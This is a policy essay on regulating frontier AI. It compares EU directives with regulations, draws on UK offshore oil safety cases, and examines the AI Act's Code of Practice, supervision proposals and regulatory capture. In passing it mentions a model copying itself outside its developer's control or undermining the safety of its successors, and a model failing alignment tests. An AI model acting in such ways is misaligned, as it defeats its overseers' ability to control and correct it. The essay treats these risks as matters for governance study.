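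British employers and unions both objected. In a joint statement reported by Out-Law News (2012), a law firm's news service, the trade body Oil and Gas UK and the two main offshore unions predicted a "serious detrimental impact" on safety. They said that Britain would have to rewrite or revoke much of its law, and that operators would have to redraft almost 300 approved submissions and get them accepted again, which would take engineers and inspectors away from real hazards. British waters held almost half of the EU's nearly 1,000 installations, while most member states had no offshore industry. The unions' support makes it harder to dismiss the campaign as companies protecting their profits, because union members would have suffered most from a weak regime.

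Neither side objected to goal-setting. The Commission said it wanted to promote the North Sea regulators' approach, and it was using the British system as its template. The two sides disagreed on how much freedom to give governments, though they largely agreed on how much to give oil companies.

The objectors won. In October 2012 the European Parliament backed an amendment to turn the proposal into a directive. Smith (2012), the Scottish member who had tabled the amendment, welcomed the vote in *Common Sense Victory on Oil and Gas*. A Council of the European Union text from the same month recast the proposal in "Directive format". When ministers adopted the law in 2013, the British energy secretary Ed Davey said Britain would not have to "rip up decades' worth of legislation", according to Out-Law News' *EU states adopt amended offshore oil and gas safety rules*.

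The European Union's *Directive 2013/30/EU* (2013) sets minimum requirements for offshore oil and gas safety. Nobody may operate an installation until the national authority has accepted a report on its major hazards, similar to a British safety case. Governments may add stricter requirements before drilling starts. Landlocked states need not apply most of the Directive, and a state with little drilling need not fully separate its safety regulator from the officials who license oil production if it keeps the regulator independent in another way. But the Commission sets the format for sharing incident data, because comparisons between countries were unreliable without a common one. Governments need comparable figures to learn from each other's methods, so even the case for letting methods vary requires some details to be set centrally.

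Britain kept all its 2005 rules and added the new duties to them. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020) reviews the result. Companies, workers' representatives and inspectors agreed that the change had preserved existing protection for workers but had not necessarily improved it. They saw some benefit in the new environmental duties, independent checks and confidential reporting. Companies particularly disliked the requirement to have a corporate policy on major accidents, which Britain had copied directly from the Directive. They thought the policy duplicated other documents, though some inspectors found it useful. This is some evidence that rules drafted nationally fit better.

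Britain still faced the paperwork that the objectors had feared from the Directive. All 320 installations had to move to the new regime, at a one-off cost to companies of about £43 million. The last did so in July 2018, nearly seven years after the Commission's proposal. But Britain kept the surrounding body of law, which its inspectors already knew.

### What the accident data show

Accidental releases of oil and gas are the usual measure of offshore safety, because they happen often enough to track and can lead to disasters like Piper Alpha. Acheampong and colleagues studied releases in British waters from 1995 to 2011, adjusting for the number of installations and their age, type, location and water depth. Releases fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period.

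The study does not isolate the effect of the safety case, because it has no data from before the reform and no comparison country. When Acheampong and colleagues add the oil price to their model, the downward trend is no longer statistically significant. Their year-by-year estimates show little change until 2004, then a drop to roughly 40% below the 1995 level in 2008–2010. The estimate for 2011 is far out of line with the rest. If the 1992 rules were responsible, their effect took a long time to appear. The timing better fits the revised rules, which took effect in April 2006, but the study does not test that explanation.

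Company managers gave a similarly mixed account. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) surveyed 21 companies. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. The evaluation estimated the industry's compliance costs at £1.2–1.4 billion to the end of 1995. The claim that the regime cut the average worker's risk by about 70% also comes from this evaluation, but the figure was based on a sample of the operating companies' own risk estimates.

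More recent counts are fairly encouraging. OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), which gives unvalidated figures from the industry body, shows no major releases in 2024 or 2025 and a fall in "significant" ones from 27 to 19. However, HSE (2025) recorded in the minutes of a May meeting that total releases had risen in 2024 and that some significant gas releases had received a lower classification because of their location or limited potential to escalate. A union representative at the meeting also reported maintenance backlogs.

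Some critics think the regime gives companies too much freedom. Woolfson argues in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* that the industry used the language of "modern goal-setting" to resist any rule with a specific target. Failures of goal-setting law in building safety raise the same concern.

Even perfect data on offshore releases would be better evidence about safety cases than about directives, because the regulation the Commission proposed would also have required something very like a safety case. The offshore episode shows that replacing a national regime has real drawbacks, but not that 27 national versions of a duty make anyone safer than a single EU-wide version.

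### How far frontier AI resembles offshore drilling

By 2011, British officials had assessed safety cases for almost two decades, so Britain had expertise to protect. When the EU wrote its duties for frontier developers, no member state had a comparable regime that the new law might have damaged. The argument against disrupting existing arrangements now counts against a directive, because a directive would disrupt the regime run by the AI Office.

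An oil platform also stands in one country's waters, where inspectors can visit it and order work to stop. An AI developer may train a model in one country, keep copies of the weights in several others and sell access in all 27 member states. One of the Commission's better arguments for an EU regulation was that mobile drilling rigs moved between very different regimes, and a frontier model can operate under every regime at once.

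Offshore accidents are understood well enough that Directive 2013/30/EU can define a major accident largely by listing physical events, such as an explosion, a fire or a loss of well control, that kill or seriously injure people or have a significant potential to do so. British operators reported 4,294 releases between 1992 and 2012, which gives engineers a basis for estimating how often equipment fails. National regulators can therefore use different methods and still aim at the same result. Nobody has comparable frequencies for the worst outcomes of frontier AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. If 27 authorities each defined a near miss, they might not be trying to prevent the same things.

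The most important difference is where the harm falls. A blowout can send oil into a neighbour's waters, but it mainly threatens the crew, coast and energy supply of the state that licensed the well, so that state has a strong reason to be careful. In the simple model of 27 states, a host that decides alone chooses a fraction of the best joint level equal to its own share of the benefit. That fraction is one twenty-seventh when the benefit spreads evenly, but 90% if 90% of the benefit stays at home, as it might with an oil platform.

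On all four points, frontier AI is a weaker candidate for national rules than offshore drilling was. A directive could reduce the last problem by setting a high minimum standard, but a more detailed directive would leave governments less choice.

### What American states add to the argument

The United States offers a parallel, since California and New York both enacted laws on frontier AI safety in 2025, before Congress had passed any. If federal law had reserved the subject for Congress, neither state could have done so. Supporters of state action conclude that a central government should leave lower levels of government room to legislate, because it may be deadlocked, captured by industry or slow.

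Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice, gave the classic version of the argument in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Offshore safety fits that description fairly well, because Britain tried the safety case largely at its own risk and other countries could look at the results. After Deepwater Horizon, some people urged the United States to replace its prescriptive rules with something closer to the British approach, as Paterson recounts in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*.

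Frontier AI is much less suited to this kind of experiment. If one state's weak law lets a dangerous model through, people in every other state are exposed to it. The results are also hard to interpret, because the same models are used everywhere. Suppose California requires outside testing, Texas doesn't, and neither suffers a disaster. The testing may have protected both states, or there may have been no danger. States can still learn practical things from each other, such as whether developers report incidents on time, what compliance costs, and which definitions cause confusion. These lessons help a legislature that is about to write its own law, but knowing which law prevents accidents would help much more.

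State rules often differ without conflicting, although developers object that they would face conflicting ones. If one state wants an incident report within three days and another within fifteen, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within three. But then the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, including people who had no vote there, which is odd for a policy meant to respect local choice. Rules do conflict if one state orders a developer to publish the results of a dangerous-capability test and another forbids it. Even compatible rules cost money because lawyers must check each one, and this expense is hardest on small developers.

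The parallel is also limited, because American states filled a gap left by Congress, whereas a directive exists only once the EU has legislated. The American experience is therefore a better argument for letting member states exceed an EU minimum than for asking each of them to write the basic duties.

### Duties that still suit national choice

National discretion makes most sense where the law has to work through existing national institutions, most clearly the courts. Member states have different rules on evidence, appeals, compensation and searches. An EU law can require effective penalties and quick access to a developer's premises without prescribing a procedure for either. Governments can be slow to write such provisions, as they were when transposing cybersecurity law, so a directive would need firm deadlines.

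Emergency response is similar. The offshore Directive requires national authorities to draw up external emergency plans and cooperate with their neighbours. If someone used an AI model to attack hospital computers, the response would depend on that country's police, health service and cybersecurity agency. One government might put its interior ministry in charge and another a civilian agency, and either arrangement could work. Governments would still need a common way to warn each other, because the same attack could reach a second country within minutes.

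Public bodies' own use of AI leaves the most room for local decisions. A city that uses a frontier model to answer questions about housing benefit can decide when a human must check the answer, and its residents bear most of the consequences if it decides badly. Police forces, schools and hospitals already answer to different ministries, regions or independent boards in different countries. A directive could require every public body to name someone responsible for its AI systems and give people a way to challenge a decision. Each member state could then choose who hears the complaint.

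## The case for one EU-wide law with the detail left to standards and codes

The AI Act gives national governments almost no say in developers' duties and leaves most of the technical detail for later. The European Commission's 2021 *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains why.

The Commission based the proposal on Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to pass laws for the functioning of the single market. Some governments were already considering their own rules on AI, and the Commission expected these to split the market and leave companies unsure of their obligations. On subsidiarity, it argued that member states could not achieve the law's aims alone, because AI often relies on large and varied datasets and can be part of any product that circulates in the EU. It also argued that differing national rules would obstruct trade and fail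 to keep people safe across the EU.

The trade argument would apply equally to ordinary consumer products, but the safety argument is stronger for frontier AI than the Commission suggested in 2021, because weak rules in one country can put people in all the others at risk.

The Commission chose an EU regulation because it wanted the definition of AI, the bans and the classification of systems to be the same in every member state. Under a directive, a recruitment tool might have counted as high-risk in Austria but not in Hungary. The Commission did not quantify this advantage. Its impact assessment compared options of varying scope and strictness, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI systems, but it did not compare a regulation with a directive.

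The Commission also claims in the proposal that its provisions are "not overly prescriptive". This refers to governments, which could organise their own market surveillance and decide how to encourage innovation. That discretion is small and doesn't affect what developers must do. Developers get their freedom from a separate passage on high-risk systems, under which technical solutions may come from standards, other specifications or the provider's own engineering knowledge. The Commission thought this flexibility particularly important because it would let providers keep up with technical progress. It also proposed giving itself the power to add to the list of high-risk uses later.

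Under the proposal, standards committees, companies and the Commission itself therefore have a choice that governments do not. This is consistent, because differences between countries and outdated technical rules are separate problems. But the Commission also promised legal certainty, and a uniform text provides little certainty until someone fills in the detail. This problem has already arisen with high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties that apply to them, partly because the standards were late.

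### Why general-purpose models got a code

The 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, national governments in the Council wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, while the European Parliament wanted separate duties for what it called foundation models. The final Act includes separate duties, which were due to apply in August 2025, only a year after the Act entered into force.

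That left too little time for harmonised standards, and there was also less tested practice to put in them. The high-risk requirements grew out of ethics guidelines that more than 350 organisations had tried out, and the Commission could say that many careful companies already met them. Legislators had no similar trial for frontier models. They opted for codes of practice, which experts could write faster and revise more easily. *Recital 117* of the Act, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, calls codes a "central tool" for compliance.

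Legislators also gave companies a reason to cooperate. Article 56 of the Act required a code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could impose its own common rules, which companies might have liked less.

### How experts drafted the Code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them led the Safety and Security chapter, the only one of the Code's three chapters that deals with systemic risk. The nine included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they say they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking and were appointed nine months earlier.

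Developers, academics and civil society groups commented on successive drafts. The process had more than 1,000 participants, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online summary. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), for example, appeared in March, with survey responses due by the end of that month. The experts then decided what to change.

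*Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the Commission published the final text of the Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. Developers had 23 days to read it before their duties began. After publication, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, confirmed that the Code was adequate.

### What signing changes

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a developer signs the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the developer follows it. Signatories were likely to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state at the start of the Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice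 for General-Purpose AI Models*.

Developers that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties as those that do. The Commission expects them to explain how they comply, for instance with a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A developer that rejects the Code may therefore still have to assess itself against it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that when the AI Office sent those requests in August 2026, it expected companies to have signed the Code or to be meeting its three chapters in another way.

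The 2024 text of the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, let the Commission formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council removed this power in 2026, reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need such approval. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the legal duties and publish its conclusion.

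Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but if it changes the text, it can only invite signatories to sign the new version. Some might refuse to sign a much stricter version, which limits how far the AI Office can tighten the Code as models become more dangerous.

Most of the best-known Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that accept the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list has changed over time: Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories. Many signatories don't build models advanced enough for the Safety and Security chapter to matter. In July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers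 began, OpenAI publicly described how its practices match the Code, according to Daws' *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026).

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. It had complained that the text was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path", as TechInformed reported. No Chinese company was on the first list. The AI Act covers all these developers if they offer their models in the EU, but the AI Office has to do more work to find out how the absent ones manage their risks.

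### One risk from identification to reporting

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Companies could use it to repair their systems, but criminals could also use it to break into them. If the developer has signed the Code, it must follow the process that Samwald and colleagues set out in the Safety and Security chapter.

It starts by identifying the risk. The developer can't leave this one out, because the chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

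- large-scale cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer then writes scenarios in which the harm could occur, such as a gang using the model to shut down an electricity grid. The developer decides how many to write and how detailed to make them.

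Next, the developer must analyse the risk by gathering background information, testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the test results, and the testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searches and finds none who are qualified, or the model is no riskier than one that has already been assessed. But the developer chooses the tests and the evaluators, and its estimate can be as rough as "moderate".

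The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter requires it to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also allow a safety margin, justify its criteria, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. But the chapter does not specify where any tier should begin, how wide the margin should be or what probability of disaster is too high.

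One developer might withhold any model that doubles the speed of a skilled attacker, while another might withhold only models that can break into a well-defended network unaided. Both could meet the chapter's formal requirements. An EU regulation can therefore set the same rules in every country and still leave large differences between companies.

Some signatories had already drawn such lines for themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared parts of the Code with the companies' own safety frameworks. The versions it used for OpenAI and Anthropic date from April and May 2025, before the Code came out. Meta refused to sign the Code but has its own framework for managing risk.

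If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it and assess it again. For safeguards on the model's behaviour, the chapter mostly gives examples, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or giving access only to vetted users. The developer can choose among these or find others, but the safeguards it uses must be robust against attempts to get round them.

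The chapter is much more specific about theft of the model. At a minimum, the developer must plan for insiders and for outside attackers with roughly ten experienced professionals, several months and €1 million. It must keep a register of everywhere the weights are stored, encrypt them with at least 256-bit security, and check every six months who has access. The developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The chapter sets no similar minimum for attacks by foreign governments, so the developer has to judge whether to expect them.

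Finally, the developer must normally submit a report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the developer must usually update the report every six months. If a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning of the model's involvement. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines give a precise meaning to the Act's "without undue delay". The Code is more precise about matters such as deadlines and encryption than about how much danger the public should have to accept.

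### How later interpretation fills in the Code

Even the more detailed parts of the Code, such as Commitment 8, need interpretation. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify who in the company should do so. Commitment 8 requires developers to assign responsibility, provide resources and promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1 divides the responsibility into four parts: overseeing how the company manages risk, managing the risk itself, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate.

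The measure also describes one arrangement that would normally satisfy it. Under that arrangement, for example, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. A large company could copy this almost directly into its organisation chart.

In October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The report examines the measure's wording, context and purpose, as a court would, and draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then recommends priorities for developers and provides a detailed checklist for the measure.

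The checklist came more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began. It is not law, but a developer that departs from it may find it harder to persuade the AI Office that its own arrangement is good enough. A company now has to read three documents, only one of them written by legislators, to find out what "assess and mitigate" means for its management structure.

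Others are also interpreting the Code. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the "high-level description" of a developer's risk processes required by one measure should cover how the developer will carry out Commitments 2 to 6, from identifying risks to securing the model. Signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Interpreting the Code in these ways is much quicker than amending the Act, and it allows the meaning of the text to develop with experience. It also gives the companies another opportunity to influence the rules they must follow.

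### Who should decide what is acceptable

The main objection to this model is that it lets unelected experts and the regulated companies settle questions of value. For example, the four mandatory risks include harmful manipulation but not discrimination, environmental damage or child sexual abuse material. The chapter mentions these only as examples that developers must draw on when they compile their own list of possible risks. There may be good reasons for the distinction, since the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only dangers specific to the most capable models. But the experts still had to decide which harms mattered most, and no parliament voted on their decision.

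The companies' influence is less visible. The chapter defines "best practice" as whatever the developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. In many places it requires the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice, so companies can't just agree among themselves on a low standard. But the companies do much of the research that determines the state of the art. They also set their own risk tiers, which may be the most important choice in the system.

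Article 56 gives the public some protection by requiring codes to take due account of the interests of everyone concerned, "including affected persons" (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025), but does not give them a vote. The 2026 amendment weakened political control a little further. Previously, a committee of national officials would have voted on any Commission decision to give the Code general validity. Governments now only give an opinion through the AI Board, though the Commission must take "utmost account" of it.

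Supporters reply that the drafting needs people who understand the models. Few members of parliament could judge whether a cybersecurity test is any good, and the companies know things about their models that nobody else does. The Commission also put independent experts, rather than the companies, in charge of the drafting. Meta's refusal to sign and xAI's complaint of "overreach" about the chapters it rejected suggest that the companies did not get everything they wanted.

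This is a good reason to let experts choose the tests, but a weaker reason to let them choose the acceptable level of risk. An engineer may be able to estimate how much a model would help someone attack a power grid, but cannot work out from that expertise how large a chance of a blackout people should accept in exchange for a better model.

Supporters also point out that the Commission has the final say. It decides whether the Code is adequate, and since August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to models and have them recalled, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But the power to decide whether the Code is adequate does little to answer the objection, because the Commission judges the Code against Article 55, which sets no acceptable level of risk. The Commission therefore has no clear legal ground for rejecting a code that lets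 developers set that level.

The Commission's power over individual developers is more useful. Because signatories must justify their tiers, the AI Office can tell a company that its justification is poor and its threshold is too high. To win that argument, officials would need to understand the model almost as well as the people who built it. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

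## The case for broad duties under a strong supervisor, with rules added later

Broad duties would be much more useful if officials understood frontier models well enough to tell a developer when its precautions fall short. Schuett and colleagues, whose proposal relies on such officials, want legislators to begin with broad duties, such as reducing the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, and to have a regulator closely monitor how each developer carries them out. The regulator would urgently need to build its expertise. As good practices emerged, rules would gradually replace many of the broad duties.

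The proposed oversight is intrusive. Developers might have to submit a safety case, much as operators of British oil platforms do, before deploying a new model. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent evaluators would test models for dangerous capabilities and check that companies follow their own safety policies. Only the few companies at the frontier would face all this.

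### Choosing the level of detail

Schuett and colleagues treat detail as a spectrum, with "drive at a reasonable speed" near one end and a limit of 70 miles per hour near the other. They choose a position for each requirement separately, because a single law may need detailed rules on reporting and broad ones on testing. They also choose separately for legislation, government agency rules (which in the EU include delegated acts) and voluntary standards, with each level adding detail to the one above.

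Policymakers first decide how specific the requirement should be at most:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Do they know what behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- How far do developers' interests match the aim of the law?

They then decide who should write the detail:

- Who has the expertise and the information?
- How often will the text need updating, and how hard is that?
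- Do the writers' own interests match the aim of the law?
- Can a higher body oversee the writers, or take the task back?

The answers don't add up to a score, and Schuett and colleagues call the framework "a rather coarse tool". Some answers support both specific rules and broad duties. If developers' interests diverge from the public's, legislators may want specific rules because they can't trust companies to interpret a broad duty honestly. But such companies will also look for loopholes in specific rules.

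Regulation does not always become more detailed over time. US nuclear regulators began with specific rules and moved towards broader ones from the 1990s, because the specific rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. They had started out knowing more than the industry because the US military developed nuclear technology first. AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, which makes it harder for them to begin with specific rules.

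### A duty that stays broad and a duty that can be a rule

Schuett and colleagues apply their questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed before its 2023 AI summit. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", means having an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. In it, the developer names the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, promises to test for them, sets out the safeguards, and promises to pause if it can't put them in place.

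Schuett and colleagues would keep this duty broad. Developers had only begun to set capability thresholds, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards would be adequate, so a specific text could easily require the wrong thing. The companies had most of the expertise, as well as unpublished information about their models. A policy might also need updating faster than legislators, regulators or standards bodies could manage. Schuett and colleagues would therefore have the statute require a policy and describe its purpose and main parts. They think the statute could be at least as specific as the commitments that companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. The regulator would then judge whether each company's policy is good enough.

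The law can already set precise rules for reporting to the government. Officials know roughly what to ask for, and many developers already publish model cards, which summarise a model's properties. Developers have a reason to withhold information, to protect their intellectual property, and a precise list of what they must report makes withholding it harder. Regulators can write this list themselves because they routinely collect information.

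Toner and Fist reached a similar view after running workshops on frontier AI in 2023. Their list covered the computing power used in training, key facts about the training data and the model's design, test results, and the developer's risk management and security practices. They thought it was too early to require particular tests. Developers could first report the tests they were already running, and regulators could later require the best of them.

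### Seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues rest their recommendations on seven assumptions:

- A: Nobody understands the risks of frontier AI well, and they change quickly.
- B: Many safety practices are at an early stage.
- C: Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- D: Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- E: Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- F: Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
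- G: Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

They accept that more rules from the start might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong. They wrote when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were among the most capable models, so each assumption needs checking against evidence from 2025 and 2026.

AI risks are still hard to measure. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will suffer damage, but *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that AI has no agreed equivalent. The source of the risks may also be changing. According to the essay, the most serious ones are likely to come from models that a company uses for its own AI research, perhaps long before release. A rule that applied only at release would come too late to stop such a model from undermining the safety of its successors or copying itself outside the company's control.

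Safety practices have matured unevenly. The EU's Code of Practice is already precise about encryption and incident deadlines, so some duties are ready to become rules. Other practices are unfinished. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies that signed the White House's AI accord promised in December 2026 to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline suggests that not all six had such standards already.

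Developers do have large advantages in inventing safety practices, including unrestricted access to their own models and much higher salaries. Schuett and colleagues cite OpenAI, which developed a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. But they also credit METR, a non-profit evaluator, with first developing the capability scaling policy. Outsiders can evidently design good governance practices, even if they are at a disadvantage on techniques that need model access.

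The assumption about incentives is easiest to test on promises that lose developers money or market share. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited the decision in a November statement calling the company unsafe. Keeping a promise to pause would lose a company more money or market share than any other part of a capability scaling policy, so competition is most likely to weaken that promise.

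A supervisor who checked only whether Anthropic followed its own policy could have found the company compliant both before and after the change. A broad legal duty to keep risk acceptable would give the supervisor grounds to object to the weaker policy. The duty would also bind competitors, which matters because a company that pauses alone may fall behind without making anyone much safer.

A more encouraging example is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. So a company's own standards can stop a launch. However, OpenAI both set the standards and made the decision, and it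 might have decided differently under more commercial pressure.

These two decisions suggest that safety still depends heavily on what each company chooses to do, which supports the assumption about incentives. But two cases are too few to show how often developers keep their promises, and broken promises are harder to spot than cancelled launches.

Outside auditors could make broken promises easier to spot. According to Stan, the six companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. But the pledges are voluntary, and they set no deadline for the audits. The auditors may also start work a month before the companies' minimum standards are due, when there would be little to audit against. Schuett and colleagues want independent checks to complement a regulator that can correct the problems auditors find, but the pledges don't provide one.

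Regulators now have better access to information than in 2024, at least in the EU, where the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models since August 2026. Their expertise is still limited, so it matters whether judging a safety practice is much easier than specifying one. Schuett and colleagues say it is, but offer little evidence. They are probably right about omissions. An official can notice that a developer tested a model only in English without knowing how to design the ideal test. But if a polished safety case rests on a wrong estimate, finding the mistake may take as much skill as writing the case. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a record to show whether they are right.

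The leading developers can still cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues had in mind companies worth billions, with millions of customers. The assumption that developers can cope will weaken if dangerous capabilities become cheap enough for small companies to reproduce, because those companies would face the same vague duties with far fewer lawyers.

### What a supervisor does

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes how close oversight could work. He uses "supervision" to mean wide powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. The approach comes from banking, where officials can read internal risk assessments, interview staff at all levels and require changes when they see something worrying. For frontier AI, it would work roughly as follows:

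1. The law forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.
2. The developer reports regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors can ask for more information and observe internal meetings.
3. At first, supervisors mainly spread good practices from one developer to another.
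4. If they find a serious risk, they can delay a release, require changes to the model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

Supervisors therefore hold strong powers before they know exactly when they will need them. Wills also expects supervisors to be more lenient with companies that cooperate, which gives companies a reason to be open.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that occasional inspections would be much less effective than continuous supervision, because companies learn to satisfy a predictable check without becoming safer. Bank supervisors usually start by examining how a bank manages risk and dig deeper if something looks wrong. An AI supervisor could do the same, for instance by trying to reproduce a surprising test result. Bank supervisors spend most of their time reviewing the reports that banks regularly submit, but they also meet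 staff and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also favours regulating large developers as companies rather than regulating their individual models. American law often takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A supervisor who oversees the whole company can also see how it uses unreleased models.

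This kind of attention is expensive. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15–20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The AI Office's 36 model evaluators would fill about two such teams. The cost is manageable for frontier AI because, by the essay's count, only three to six US companies are at the frontier, and regulators could charge them fees.

Even so, Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should use supervision only where no other approach would work and where the aim is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion. He does not recommend it for most industries, but he thinks frontier AI meets both conditions.

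### One supervisor in place of 27 governments

Schuett and colleagues would give discretion to the developer, which chooses how to meet a broad duty, and to a regulator that can overrule the choice, whereas a directive would give it to national governments. The questions Schuett and colleagues ask are about what people know, what they want and how fast a text needs to change. The answers for a given model hardly differ between member states, so in the EU this approach favours a single supervisor.

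Staffing is another reason to have a single supervisor. If supervising each of six developers took 15 specialists, one supervisor would need 90. If 27 national authorities each supervised all six developers, they would need 2,430 between them, and the developers would have to answer many of the same questions 27 times. Member states could instead leave each developer to the authority in its home country, but that country would then pay to protect the other 26.

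The AI Act already combines broad duties with a single supervisor for frontier models, but that supervisor is weaker than Wills would like. The AI Office normally receives a signatory's report by the time the model goes on the market, whereas Wills's supervisors would follow the model from training onwards and could delay its release. Outside experts drafted the detail in the EU's Code with comments from developers, but Schuett and colleagues would leave more of this work to the regulator wherever industry dominates the bodies that write standards.

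### Financial supervision before 2008

The proposal fails if the supervisor is unwilling or unable to challenge the companies. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was such a supervisor before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Compliance Week, it took a "light touch" approach and had been cutting its rulebook. John Tiner, then its chief executive, wanted to replace many detailed rules with broad principles. Tiner's successor, Hector Sants, defended the policy even after the mortgage lender Northern Rock got into trouble in 2007, as *Sants stands by FSA principles-based approach* reports.

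By March 2009 Sants had changed his mind. MPA's *FSA gets tough* quotes him as saying that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". He also conceded that the FSA had not seen it as its job to question a bank's overall business strategy or the risks that might materialise later, according to Central Banking's *FSA's Sants heralds "supervisory revolution"*. An AI supervisor with the same attitude might check that a developer has a safety policy without asking whether its plans for the next model are too dangerous.

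The FSA had plenty of staff by the standards of AI regulators. Sants planned to hire 280 more and said this would raise supervisory capacity by 30%, according to Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009). If capacity means headcount, the FSA already had more than 900 supervisory staff.

Sants described a regulator that took too narrow a view of its job. Banks had not necessarily captured it, though the two problems are hard to tell apart from outside. Officials may go easy on a company because they hope to work there, or because they have come to share its outlook after years of meetings. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* accepts that supervision makes capture more likely, because officials have wide discretion and use much of it in secret to protect confidential information. AI developers can also offer far higher salaries than governments.

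Schuett and colleagues respond only briefly to the concern about regulatory capture, telling regulators to be aware of it and to build up their own expertise. But they also call a collaborative relationship with developers vital, and close collaboration can lead officials to see things as the company does. Their requirement for independent evaluators is a better safeguard because it produces evidence that neither the developer nor the supervisor controls.

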